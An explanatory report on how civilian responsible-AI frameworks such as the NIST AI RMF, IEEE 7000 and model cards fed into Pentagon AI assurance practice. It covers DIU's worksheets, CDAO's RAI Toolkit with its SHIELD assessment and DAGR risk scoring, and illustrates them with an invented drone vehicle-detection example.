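# Civilian responsible AI tools in the assurance of military autonomous systems

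## What are responsible AI tools, and what does assuring an autonomous system mean?

Responsible AI tools are the risk frameworks, question worksheets, design standards and documentation templates that organisations use to keep their AI systems lawful, fair and safe. Civilian bodies wrote the best-known ones between 2018 and 2023, with products such as face recognition and hiring software in mind. Armed forces approach the same problem through weapons engineering, where they have long had to decide whether a missile or a flight-control program is good enough to issue to units. Engineers call the grounds for such a decision assurance. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as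 it is in service. Several of them work in the AI office of the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon). Since 2020, the department has tried to combine the two traditions under the name Responsible AI.

### An example: software that marks vehicles

In an invented example, a surveillance drone carries a daylight camera and an infrared camera. An onboard program examines each video frame, together with the drone's height and position. It draws a box on the operator's screen around each vehicle that looks military, with the label "possible military target" and a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the image matches the military vehicles in its training data. Engineers have set a threshold, say 0.8, below which no box appears. The operator studies the marked vehicle, compares it with other information about the area, and either dismisses the mark or reports the vehicle to a commander.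 Only the commander can order a strike. The software does not steer the drone and cannot fire weapons.

Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, is roughly this kind of system. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

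The hypothetical software can wrongly mark a farmer's lorry or miss a rocket launcher. Lowering its threshold means fewer missed launchers but more marked lorries, and engineering cannot remove the need for someone to choose between these errors.

A vehicle detector is a decision-support system when a person acts on its output. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governs it. Many autonomous systems fall between the two because they act on their own but apply no force, such as a supply drone that finds its own route. Kapusta and colleagues describe the same range by whether people are "in-the-loop, on-the-loop, or out-of-the-loop", meaning that someone must approve each action, supervises and can step in, or does neither. The category depends on how the output is used, so engineers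 who let the same vehicle detector, unchanged, guide an armed drone to its target would have built an autonomous weapon.

### The civilian tools and the people they had in mind

The broadest civilian tool is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. Congress directed NIST to produce it. The framework is voluntary, is not specific to any sector, and is meant for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI. It covers harms to individuals, communities, organisations, society and the environment, and threats to civil liberties and rights are among the first it lists. NIST also warned that the people a system harms are often not its users. This applies directly to the drone, where the user is the operator and the person at risk is the lorry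 driver.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation assigns responsibility, trains its staff and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under "map", a team describes what the system is for, which laws apply, who could be harmed and what the system cannot know. For the drone, this description might include the fact that local militias and farmers drive the same make of pickup. Mapping should give the team enough information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and recording the risks that cannot be measured. Under "manage", the organisation allocates money and staff to the risks it has found and plans how to respond to failures. NIST did not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, though it expected most users to begin with "map" once governance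 was in place.

NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Little of this directly affects a vehicle detector, but organisations that based their own guidance on the 2023 version will have to decide which version to follow.

Engineers who want something closer to a design method can use IEEE 7000 (IEEE, 2021), a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. International standards bodies adopted it a year later as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). A team first describes how and where people will use the product. It then asks stakeholders which values matter to them, ranks the answers, turns them into requirements, and designs the product to reduce the risk of violating them, keeping a record that others can inspect.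 The introduction refers to acquirers, consumers and users, "value harms", and a stronger value proposition, so the setting is plainly commercial. IEEE 7000 also requires attention to the values of the culture where the system will operate. That is demanding for a drone over another country, and it is hard to see how a military team would consult the drivers there.

Model cards and data cards are narrower. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed releasing every model with a one- or two-page record of what it is for, what it is not for, how its makers tested it and how well it did. They based the section on out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys. Their main concern was bias in systems such as face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and later work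 showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. An average score hides such failures, so Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results for each group and then for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired women as secretaries and Black men for its factories, although it hired Black women for neither job.

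This idea applies to battlefield use better than one might expect. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by instrument and environment as well as by group of people. A vehicle detector may do well on lorries overall and at night overall, but still fail on lorries at night. A model card that gives only the two overall figures would not show this failure to an operator flying at night.

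In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) did the equivalent for datasets. Over two years at Google, they worked with 12 teams on 22 cards and produced a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset, including the data's origin, how people labelled it and its intended use. When they asked 30 of the company's experts for examples of excellent documentation, the experts could not name any, though they readily gave bad examples. The experts also said that known gaps mattered to them as much as known facts. Readers need to know whether a blank field means the information is secret or nobody has it, and both will be common in a military programme.

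Both kinds of card have a limited audience. Pushkarna and colleagues wrote theirs for people who have access to technical help and decide how a dataset is used, and they recommended other formats for the public. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects, though Mitchell and colleagues had listed those people among the intended readers.

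The cards also cover only the model or the dataset. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted templates for NIST that cover datasets and models but not whole systems, because they judged the practice of documenting systems to be less mature. On the drone, "the model" would mean the detector's architecture and its learned parameters. A model card would therefore leave out the cameras, the 0.8 threshold, the screen layout and the operator's training, any of which could cause the wrong lorry to be marked.

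### The defence tradition

Pentagon safety engineers work from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard sets out an eight-step process in which engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, look for ways to mitigate it, apply them, verify that they worked, have someone accept the remaining risk, and manage it for the rest of the system's life.

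A risk rating combines judgments of severity and probability. Severity has four levels, from catastrophic to negligible. A tutorial published by NDIA, a defence industry association, defines a catastrophic mishap as one that could cause a death or a loss of $10 million or more. Hardware AI Review's *What Is MIL-STD-882E?* describes the probability scale, whose lowest level, "improbable", is for events so unlikely that engineers may assume they will never happen. A matrix turns each pair of severity and probability levels into a high, serious, medium or low risk. A catastrophic mishap with a remote chance of occurring still rates as serious.

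Software fits this scheme badly. Engineers can estimate how fast metal fatigues, but nobody may know how often a program will receive an input that makes it fail. MIL-STD-882E therefore has a special rule for software, quoted in the NDIA tutorial, under which engineers weigh the severity of a mishap against the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. Software with more control is checked more rigorously. The vehicle-marking program would probably land near the bottom of that scale, because it only informs a person. The rating is fair as long as the operator really examines each mark. If operators come to accept nearly all of them, the software in practice decides what gets reported, and engineers will have checked it less rigorously than that degree of control requires.

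The harms considered also differ from NIST's. In the 2012 edition, the Department of Defense committed itself to protecting its personnel from accidental death and injury, and its equipment and property from accidental damage. An amendment in September 2023 extended that commitment to civilians near a target. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the amendment, which followed a Pentagon action plan on civilian harm. It added a definition of civilian harm and a requirement to identify the rules on such harm that apply to each system. The plan's examples of helpful design features were rendering a weapon safe, aborting after launch and scaling the explosive yield. These are all properties of munitions, and none would prevent a detector from mistaking a lorry for a launcher.

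Lawyers review new weapons separately. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974. Reviewers consider whether the weapon causes needless suffering or is indiscriminate by nature, and whether any treaty bans it. Lawyers disagree on whether software that only recommends counts as a weapon for this purpose, so the marking program might reach a unit without such a review.

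The Pentagon divides testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check the system against its specification while they can still change the design. They might run the detector on thousands of stored images and count its errors. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it works in its mission. A detector can pass the first and fail the second if, for example, a tired operator watching four drones has only two seconds to check each mark. Kapusta and colleagues add that the Pentagon has traditionally reviewed performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics in isolation, each against its own criteria, so a system can look acceptable in every review and still have a weakness that no single review would catch.

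### Where the traditions meet: the five principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, and it says it was the first military to do so. The principles apply both in and out of combat. The middle column follows the wording of the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a voluntary self-assessment for AI projects. The right-hand column applies each principle to the invented drone.

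| Principle | What the Pentagon commits itself to | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI they develop, deploy and use | A commander cannot blame a strike on a mark on the screen |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Engineers check whether the software over-marks vehicles typical of one community |
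| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Trainers can find out which footage the detector learned from |
| Reliable | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance within them across the life cycle | If testers covered only desert by day, units use it only there |
| Governable | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system | The operator can switch the marking off in flight |

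The terms "equitable" and "reliable" in the Pentagon's AI principles resemble the language of the model card literature and of safety engineering, respectively. But the Pentagon traces the principles to the Constitution, the law of war and its existing ethical framework.

A memorandum of May 2021 reaffirmed the principles and, as GAO recounts, set six priority areas, or tenets, for putting them into practice: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the wider responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. The tenets concern how the department organises itself and add no new ethical commitments. Trust is included because the Pentagon wants Responsible AI to speed adoption and believes soldiers will not use software they doubt.

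### Considering a risk and showing that it is acceptable

Suppose the drone team is answering a self-assessment question about harm to civilians. The team writes that the software might mark civilian lorries, that it has recorded the risk, and that a named engineer will work on it. This is a good answer because many teams would never have thought of the lorries, and testers cannot look for a failure that nobody has imagined. But it does not establish how often the software makes this error, which could be for one lorry in ten or one in ten thousand.

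Assurance starts from a claim that could be false, such as "over desert, by day, the software marks fewer than one civilian vehicle in a hundred". Even this modest claim takes some effort to support. If testers show the software 300 civilian vehicles and it marks none, the result could still be luck, since software with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%, and only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test.

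Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the mission. If the drone passes over 2,000 civilian vehicles and 20 military ones in a day, the software will wrongly mark about 20 civilian vehicles as military. If it also finds 18 of the 20 military vehicles, more than half of the 38 marks the operator sees will be wrong. Software with this error rate could still make no errors in a test on 300 vehicles. The software may be useful if the operator has time to check every mark and is dangerous if not, but the completed self-assessment would be the same in both cases.

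The civilian and military traditions overlap. NIST also wants a team to demonstrate, before deployment, that the remaining risk does not exceed what the organisation will tolerate. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST released a draft method for building tailored evaluations. Neither tradition identifies a correct level of risk. NIST declines to prescribe a tolerance, and the Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". But the defence process also requires an official outside the design team to review the evidence and accept the remaining risk on the record. A team that uses the NIST framework can arrange this too, but is not obliged to.

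That obligation has mattered in the Pentagon's choice of safety standards. Federal agencies must use non-government standards where that is lawful and practical, so in 2022 a working group looked for one to replace MIL-STD-882E. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates in general safety engineering, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it. The faults it recorded included the lack of a mandatory risk matrix and of any requirement to obtain approval before exposing people to a system's hazards.

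## What did the Pentagon borrow, and how does its toolkit work?

In March 2020, a month after the Pentagon adopted its five principles, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) began trying them out on contracts. The unit buys commercial technology for the armed forces, often by paying companies to build a prototype. Its staff looked for ways to apply the principles in projects on predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis, according to the unit's own account, which Currier reproduced in *Defense Innovation Unit; Responsible AI Guidelines* (2021). On 15 November 2021, after 18 months of work, they published a first set of Responsible AI Guidelines, as Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped write them, according to VentureBeat's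 *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The guidelines follow a project through planning, development and deployment. Jared Dunnmon, the unit's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that they are almost like three flow charts, with a worksheet for each phase. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, officials and contractors design a system to solve a given problem during planning, then write, evaluate and revise its code during development and put it to work during deployment. They use the worksheets to record who might use the technology, who might be harmed and how, and what would prevent the harm. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* that these questions apply both before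 anyone builds the system and after it is deployed.

DIU tried the worksheets on projects fairly close to civilian business. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* describes the two case studies in the guidelines, one on healthcare, with Google among the suppliers, and the other on foreign attempts to influence opinion. Of the other projects, underwater autonomy is probably the closest to a weapon. The unit's training workshops used a fictional fleet of pizza delivery drones.

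In 2022, 11 companies building prototypes for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) piloted the guidelines, and DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* candidly describes the problems. One company would not explain how it checked for unintended bias, for fear of revealing details of its algorithm. DIU promised confidentiality, dropped any suggestion that it needed source code, and accepted a description of the company's metrics. Other companies were unsure whether the guidelines were law and sent them to their lawyers. The guidelines are not law, but a contract can require a company to complete the worksheets to DIU's satisfaction.

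Some of the first answers were too short to show whether a project complied. DIU concluded that it should have told companies how much effort it expected, and suggested two to six hours per worksheet, or roughly 6 to 18 hours for all three. Questions about possible harms would take longer than questions about metrics. DIU's staff also had to put in time. Each project had a program manager, a technical expert, and help from a team of technical and ethical specialists, and DIU acknowledged that it was fortunate to have them.

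Monitoring after deployment was the weakest part. In many cases the Pentagon had neither the people nor the tools to check a supplier's system in use, so it relied on the supplier to monitor itself. The offices buying the systems rarely set money aside for monitoring. DIU knew of no case in which defence personnel had audited a deployed AI system.

DIU also observed that companies with a good understanding of responsible AI performed better overall, and recommended using this understanding to choose between bidders. It gave no figures, and 11 companies are too few to show whether careful answers come from good engineering or from having more staff.

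DIU sent two of its requests to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI policy. DIU wanted guidance on which civilian standards suppliers should follow, since several bodies had issued competing ones. It also wanted a short screening tool to decide how much review each project needed, because the risks varied widely and nobody had a systematic way to sort them.

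According to the review, DIU counted the worksheet process as successful if the issues had "at least been surfaced and documented", even if nobody had resolved them. DIU sensibly wanted companies to feel free to admit weaknesses without fear of losing a contract.

### From the worksheets to the toolkit

In June 2022, the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which set out 64 lines of effort, or work programmes, under the six tenets of the 2021 memorandum. Under the tenet of warfighter trust, for example, the department was to achieve "justified confidence" through training and testing, according to CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a webinar from one of the Pentagon's technical information centres. The Pathway also directed the department to build tools, and CDAO describes the RAI Toolkit as the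 Pathway's cornerstone. CDAO's responsible AI staff built the toolkit with a council drawn from across the department and with outside experts. CDAO announced it on 14 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023).

CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* names DIU's guidelines and worksheets, the NIST AI RMF and IEEE 7000 as the toolkit's three main sources. CDAO does not label individual questions by origin, but resemblances show where some came from.

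The toolkit borrows most visibly from NIST. One of its questions, about whether an organisation has policies for "mapping, measuring, and managing" AI risk, follows the opening of NIST's "govern" function almost word for word. The toolkit's risk guide also adopts NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced", and NIST's four responses to a risk (accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid it).

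The toolkit most likely takes its basic format from the DIU worksheets, with a team answering questions about users, harms and responsibilities at each phase of a project. IEEE 7000 is the most plausible source for the steps in which the team identifies stakeholders, collects their concerns, and turns them into technical requirements. The toolkit also includes data cards and model cards, which the team fills in and keeps up to date.

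CDAO also attached a catalogue of software and guides, the *RAI Tools List*, which contains about 70 open-source products in common use in industry. CDAO presents them as illustrations, so a team could learn from the list what kind of software would detect bias in its data. CDAO does not endorse any of the products and tells staff to go through the normal approval process before installing one. It expected to replace many of them with tools built or bought for the department.

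The additions for defence mostly concern people and setting. CDAO tied the questions to the five principles and took its list of job roles from the Pentagon's catalogue of digital occupations. It added questions about treaties and allies, testing the devices in a swarm together, and whether the design reduces "moral injuries", the lasting distress of people who have taken part in something they believe was wrong. It also wrote a new guide to rating risk, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR).

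Johnson and Hanna (2024) explained the method behind this mixture in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*. Matthew Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, and his team identified the kinds of tool that the Constitution, executive orders and the five principles would each require. They also surveyed the tools and frameworks already on the market, so they knew which required tools did not exist and had to be developed.

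### SHIELD, from intake to use

The questions make up an assessment called SHIELD, which stands for set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring. These activities run through seven project stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. A team can join at any stage, though CDAO recommends starting at the beginning. In the web version, the team first selects a project type, which adjusts the questions and the suggested tools.

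**Set foundations.** CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* begins with research. The team looks up incidents in similar projects, lists the laws and policies that apply and why, and identifies the senior people who will answer for the legal, ethical and safety risks. It then charts everyone with a stake in the project by interest and influence. If the team cannot reach some of these people, CDAO suggests finding another body to represent them. The drone team cannot interview lorry drivers in a country where the drone may one day fly, but it could talk to an aid agency that runs lorries there. The team also writes down the intended use and its limits, which for the drone might be desert, daylight, and an operator who looks at every mark.

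**Hone operationalizations.** The team does most of its thinking in this step, which covers the ideation and assessment stages. It translates what the mission needs into functions, and the functions into specifications. For example, the need to "find rocket launchers before they fire" might become the function "mark launchers as soon as they enter the frame", and then a specified detection rate at a given height. Next, the team assesses the risks and writes statements of concern, each one or two factual sentences long, with an estimate of impact and likelihood. A statement can also describe an opportunity, such as retraining the drone team's software on the marks that operators dismiss.

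Every requirement and statement then needs a measure and a benchmark for success and failure. CDAO asks the team whether one type of error is worse than another in its case, and how error rates differ between sub-populations. It also asks many questions about the data, such as whether some classes are too rare, whether the data is out of date, and whether the people who labelled it brought their own biases. The team formally decides whether AI suits the task, or whether an ordinary tool would do, only after these steps. That seems late, since by then the team has written specifications for an AI system and analysed the data to train it.

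**Improve and innovate.** The team applies its mitigations with help from the tools list. The Department of Defense gives an example that fits the drone, a project that detects and tracks objects and must satisfy the "governable" principle. For this project, it recommends tools that estimate how competent the software is to judge a given image. Some quantify the software's uncertainty, and others detect images unlike anything in its training data. If the drone flew over snow for the first time, such a tool could warn the operator that the marks were unreliable.

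**Evaluate.** Engineers test each component alone and then all of them together. CDAO asks whether they have tried natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, gradual changes in the data, and human error or misuse. Operational testing and user training come next, with a check on whether the training worked. Some of the questions are very brief for what they cover. Operational testing can take a military test organisation months, but the only question about it is whether the team has done it in an operational context and on operational hardware, which a team could truthfully answer "yes" after a single flight.

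Under **Log for traceability**, the team sets up a way to report incidents and find their causes, decides how to audit the system, and updates its documents. CDAO also asks what protects whistleblowers and, "if appropriate", how people harmed by the system can seek redress. An office handling job applications might give an address for appeals, but it is less clear what the drone team should write.

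**Detect.** Once units are using the system, the team keeps checking that the task is still the one it designed for, that the incoming data remains valid and secure, and that new data does not make the software worse. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* places these checks under its last stage, "use". On paper, they address DIU's complaint about monitoring, but they don't provide the money or staff that DIU found missing.

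### Who answers, what a gate does, and what comes out

No single person could answer everything in SHIELD, so CDAO has tagged each item with the roles concerned, from mission commander to data steward, and the part each should play. Under this scheme, which management consultants call RASCI, one person is responsible for doing the work, another is accountable for it and gives final approval, and others support the work, are consulted before a decision, or are informed of the outcome. On the drone project, a data scientist might do the work on error rates while the program manager approves it, the test specialist advises, and the mission commander hears the result. In a team of two, each person would hold several of these roles.

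CDAO marks some items as gates, which it recommends that a team address before moving to the next stage. The Department of Defense gives the toolkit no legal or policy authority of its own, and leaves projects to define many gates more precisely, including the performance measure and the threshold. It planned a later tool to settle who would be accountable for setting a gate and for passing through it. A team with little time can filter the toolkit to show only the gates, a version once called RAI Toolkit LITE.

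The official who could stop a project therefore has to come from elsewhere. CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* prompts a team to name who decides to return to an earlier version of the software and who decides to switch it off. The team can answer by naming the program manager, whose career may depend on delivering the system.

At the end, the team can download its answers as a PDF to read or in a data format that lets colleagues continue the work. According to CDAO's instructions, the web application stores no responses, so the team's local copies are the only ones. But the application's home page recommends creating an account to save projects and share them in a workspace. With local files alone, CDAO could not have seen which statements of concern recurred across projects unless teams sent their files in. Johnson and Hanna showed that an oversight dashboard for that purpose was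 still in development in February 2024.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires a project to show that it has plans for staying consistent with the five principles, and the toolkit's answers can help show this. Johnson's team was planning a version of the toolkit for the directive's reviews and intended to rehearse it in mock reviews. The vehicle-marking software would not need such a review because it is a decision-support system.

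### How DAGR classifies and scores a risk

CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* starts from a business technique called PEST analysis, which classifies outside influences on a company as political, economic, social or technological. CDAO added two more categories and rearranged the initials into STOPES. A team is supposed to look for risks in every category.

| Factor | What CDAO includes | A risk on the drone project |
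|---|---|---|
| Social | Community, income, education, race and ethnicity, public perceptions | The software marks vehicles typical of one ethnic group more often |
| Technological | Effects of a system that is broken, compromised or wrong; technical supply chain | Dust on the lens lowers the detection rate |
| Operational | Military operations, legal and ethical matters, reputation, how people and machines interact | Operators stop checking the marks |
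| Political | Government policy, legislation, international relations | A host country withdraws permission to fly |
| Economic | Funding, labour costs and skills, contractors | The only engineer who understands the detector leaves |
| Sustainability | Climate, energy use, social responsibility, human security | Residents stop using a road because drones watch it |

Within these factors, DAGR has an order of priority called DISARM: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. The team deals with data first because a model can't be expected to operate well if people collected and labelled its data badly. The team has to return to the data later because risks change while a system is in service.

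Rating starts with two judgments about each risk. The team decides whether the consequence would be minor, modest, major or extreme, after settling what those words mean for its project. It then puts the probability in one of four bands: very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (81–100%). A matrix converts each pair into a number. In CDAO's example, a likely event with an extreme consequence scores 12, and a mitigation that makes the event very unlikely cuts the score to 4. Both numbers are what one gets by ranking each scale from 1 to 4 and multiplying:

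score = probability rank × consequence rank

The team chooses a response to each risk, scores the risk again, and adds the new scores within each factor. For example, three technological risks with new scores of 1, 3 and 3 give a technological sum of 7.

DAGR also has a rule for systems that depend on each other. Suppose the drone's software passes its marks to a second program that plans routes for ground patrols. The team estimates how strongly the planner depends on the marks, as a percentage, and transfers that share of the risk:

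dependency sum = planner's own sum + (strength of dependency × detector's sum)

CDAO's example sets the strength of the dependency at 30%, so a social sum of 7 in the first system adds 2.1 to the social sum of the second. If the dependency runs both ways, the team repeats the calculation in the other direction, perhaps with a different percentage. The rule is a useful reminder that one system's faults can spread to the next, but the decimals are falsely precise because the scores are only ranks and DAGR offers no method for estimating the 30%.

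Finally, CDAO has the "decision maker" decide how much risk is acceptable. It offers one possible set of limits: every risk scores below 6, there is no risk of human or environmental harm, and no factor adds up to 30 or more. If a project doesn't meet its limits, CDAO says the decision to field it "should be escalated appropriately". It adds that DAGR's questions are not go/no-go criteria.

### Three statements of concern for the drone

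Suppose the drone team writes three statements:

1. The software marks some civilian lorries as possible military targets.
2. Operators who watch several drones at once accept marks without checking them.
3. The training footage shows few vehicles under snow, so the software may miss rocket launchers in winter.

The team defines a civilian death as an extreme consequence. If a launcher fires before anyone finds it, the team counts that as a major consequence, because other sensors are looking for launchers too. The team then estimates how likely each problem is to lead to the corresponding harm at least once in a year of flying. All the ratings here are invented and use the multiplication rule above.

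| Concern | Factor | First score | Mitigation | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked lorries | Operational | Unlikely × extreme = 8 | Nobody reports a lorry without a second source of information | Very unlikely × extreme = 4 |
| Unchecked marks | Operational | Likely × extreme = 12 | Each operator watches one drone | Unlikely × extreme = 8 |
| Missed launchers | Technological | Likely × major = 9 | The team collects winter footage and retrains the software | Unlikely × major = 6 |

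The operational sum falls from 20 to 12 and the technological sum from 9 to 6, both well under 30. The project still fails CDAO's sample limits because unchecked marks score 8, missed launchers score exactly 6, and a risk of human harm remains. No system that helps to choose targets could eliminate that risk. The drone team would have to set different limits or take the matter to a higher official.

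These scores depend heavily on the period over which the team estimates probability, a choice DAGR does not mention. Suppose the team puts the chance that a wrongly marked lorry leads to a death at 30% a year. If the risk is constant, the chance is about 3% in any one month and about 83% over five years (1 − 0.7^5). Before any mitigation, the same danger therefore scores 4, 8 or 16, depending on whether the team uses a month, a year or five years. MIL-STD-882E partly avoids this problem by defining its probability levels over the life of an item.

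The lowest probability band runs from zero to about 20%, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing a civilian and a one-in-six chance both score 4 and pass a limit of "below 6". The matrix in MIL-STD-882E is stricter about catastrophes with a remote probability.

Adding the scores is questionable too. A wrongly marked lorry is mainly dangerous when an operator accepts the mark, so the wrong mark and the failure to check it are parts of the same accident, but DAGR counts them separately. Adding scores also penalises thoroughness. A team that lists ten small operational risks, each scored 3, reaches 30 and fails the sample limit, while a less careful team that identifies only two of them scores 6 and passes.

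DAGR is therefore better at finding risks than at measuring them. Its headings might well lead an engineer to think about who drives a particular make of pickup, which the engineer would not do from reading an accuracy figure. It would be unwise to compare DAGR scores across projects or to treat a fall from 12 to 8 as a measured improvement.

The rest of SHIELD requires the team to follow up each statement. For the lorries, the team has to set up a way to revise the concern's priority, propose mitigations, and choose how to check that they work. At the assessment stage, it has to set a benchmark and say whether a false mark is worse than a missed launcher. At the testing stage, the team checks whether dust, camouflage or deliberate deception changes the result, and it updates the statement before deployment.

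The team still chooses its own metrics, error limits and sample sizes. It could count false marks per vehicle, per hour or per operator's shift, and each would give a very different impression of the same software. It could accept an error rate of 1% or 5%, and test the software on 300 vehicles or 30. In 2023 the Department of Defense promised that later versions of the toolkit would suggest benchmarks and test metrics for common uses. There are good reasons to leave these choices to people who know the mission, but those people also need their project to pass.

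The toolkit also doesn't give anyone a veto. If the test specialist thinks the lorry problem is unsolved, a RASCI role may entitle them to be consulted, but the accountable person can still approve the item, and the record would still be complete.

### The generative AI version

On 11 December 2024, CDAO released a second version of its toolkit, this one for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), this version put into practice a Pentagon memorandum of guidelines and guardrails for such systems. CDAO kept the structure and much of the content of the 2023 toolkit, revised some questions, wrote new ones, and added 33 tools.

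The most useful addition may be a screening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI is the right technology before it begins. In the original toolkit, that question came in the third stage. DIU had requested a different screening tool, one that would sort projects by risk to decide how much review each needed.

For the drone, this version would matter only if the team added something like a language model that wrote a short report on each marked vehicle. The original questions about lorries and launchers would still apply, but the team would also have to consider a new kind of failure, such as a fluent report describing a weapon that is not in the picture.

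### From "responsible" to "assurance"

CDAO now offers the toolkit as the AI Assurance Toolkit, on its page *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*. No dated announcement gives the day of the change. Johnson still called it the RAI Toolkit in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, slides posted in September 2025. CDAO's product page *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit* also uses the old name, but it refers to the "DoW AI Ethical Principles". The administration introduced the name Department of War (DoW) in September 2025, so CDAO must have renamed the toolkit after that. The web application's undated home page, CDAO's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit*, uses a third name.

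The two product pages are nearly identical, but in the newer one CDAO replaced "responsible AI best practices" with "AI assurance best practices" and shortened "potential risks and ethical considerations" to "potential risks". It kept the reference to the ethical principles, and the toolkit is still a self-evaluation for the same kinds of users.

The questions changed more. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, an undated revision, can be compared with the original questions CDAO published for the ideation stage. CDAO originally told teams to consider harm to society, the environment, and political and economic structures, and listed privacy, human and civil rights, and bias among the possible risks. It cut all of that from the revision, leaving a general instruction to consider "the entire risk landscape". It also dropped a suggestion that teams agree on a procedure for ethical trade-offs, a question about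 measuring consistency with the five principles, and the mention of moral injury. It changed "Design to Reduce Ethical/Risk Burdens" to "Design to Reduce Risk".

DAGR no longer appears in this stage either. CDAO had planned to work with NIST to develop it into a full framework for AI risk. The revised questions instead refer teams to the *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology*, a manual on military risk in general issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

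Some additions make the revision more practical. Teams now describe how they will handle private data, identify who is responsible for each risk, and explain what they have discussed with the official who must authorise the system to operate on Pentagon networks. The last of these connects the self-assessment to someone who can block the system, though mainly on cybersecurity grounds. The revision also keeps the core of the stage. Teams still write statements of concern, consider treaties and allies, decide how much human involvement the system needs, and check error rates for "imbalanced groups". One question about the ethical principles also remains, about whether program reviews will assess alignment with them.

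The revision still has the old name, so CDAO may well have changed the questions before it changed the title. The slides also support this. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna showed one filter that sorted the questions by ethical principle and another that displayed only the gates. In the 2025 slides, Johnson no longer listed ethical principles among the filters, and the shortened set of essential questions had become the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit". He also described the toolkit as a way to document an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. The drone team's answers could supply part of such an argument, including the claims to be proved and a list of known dangers.

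## How does the military test AI and autonomous systems?

To check the drone team's claims, testers must present the software with vehicles it has not encountered before, count its mistakes, and watch soldiers use it. The Pentagon's developmental test office held its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems*, but the main documents on how to test them date from 2024 and 2025.

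### What is compulsory and what is advice

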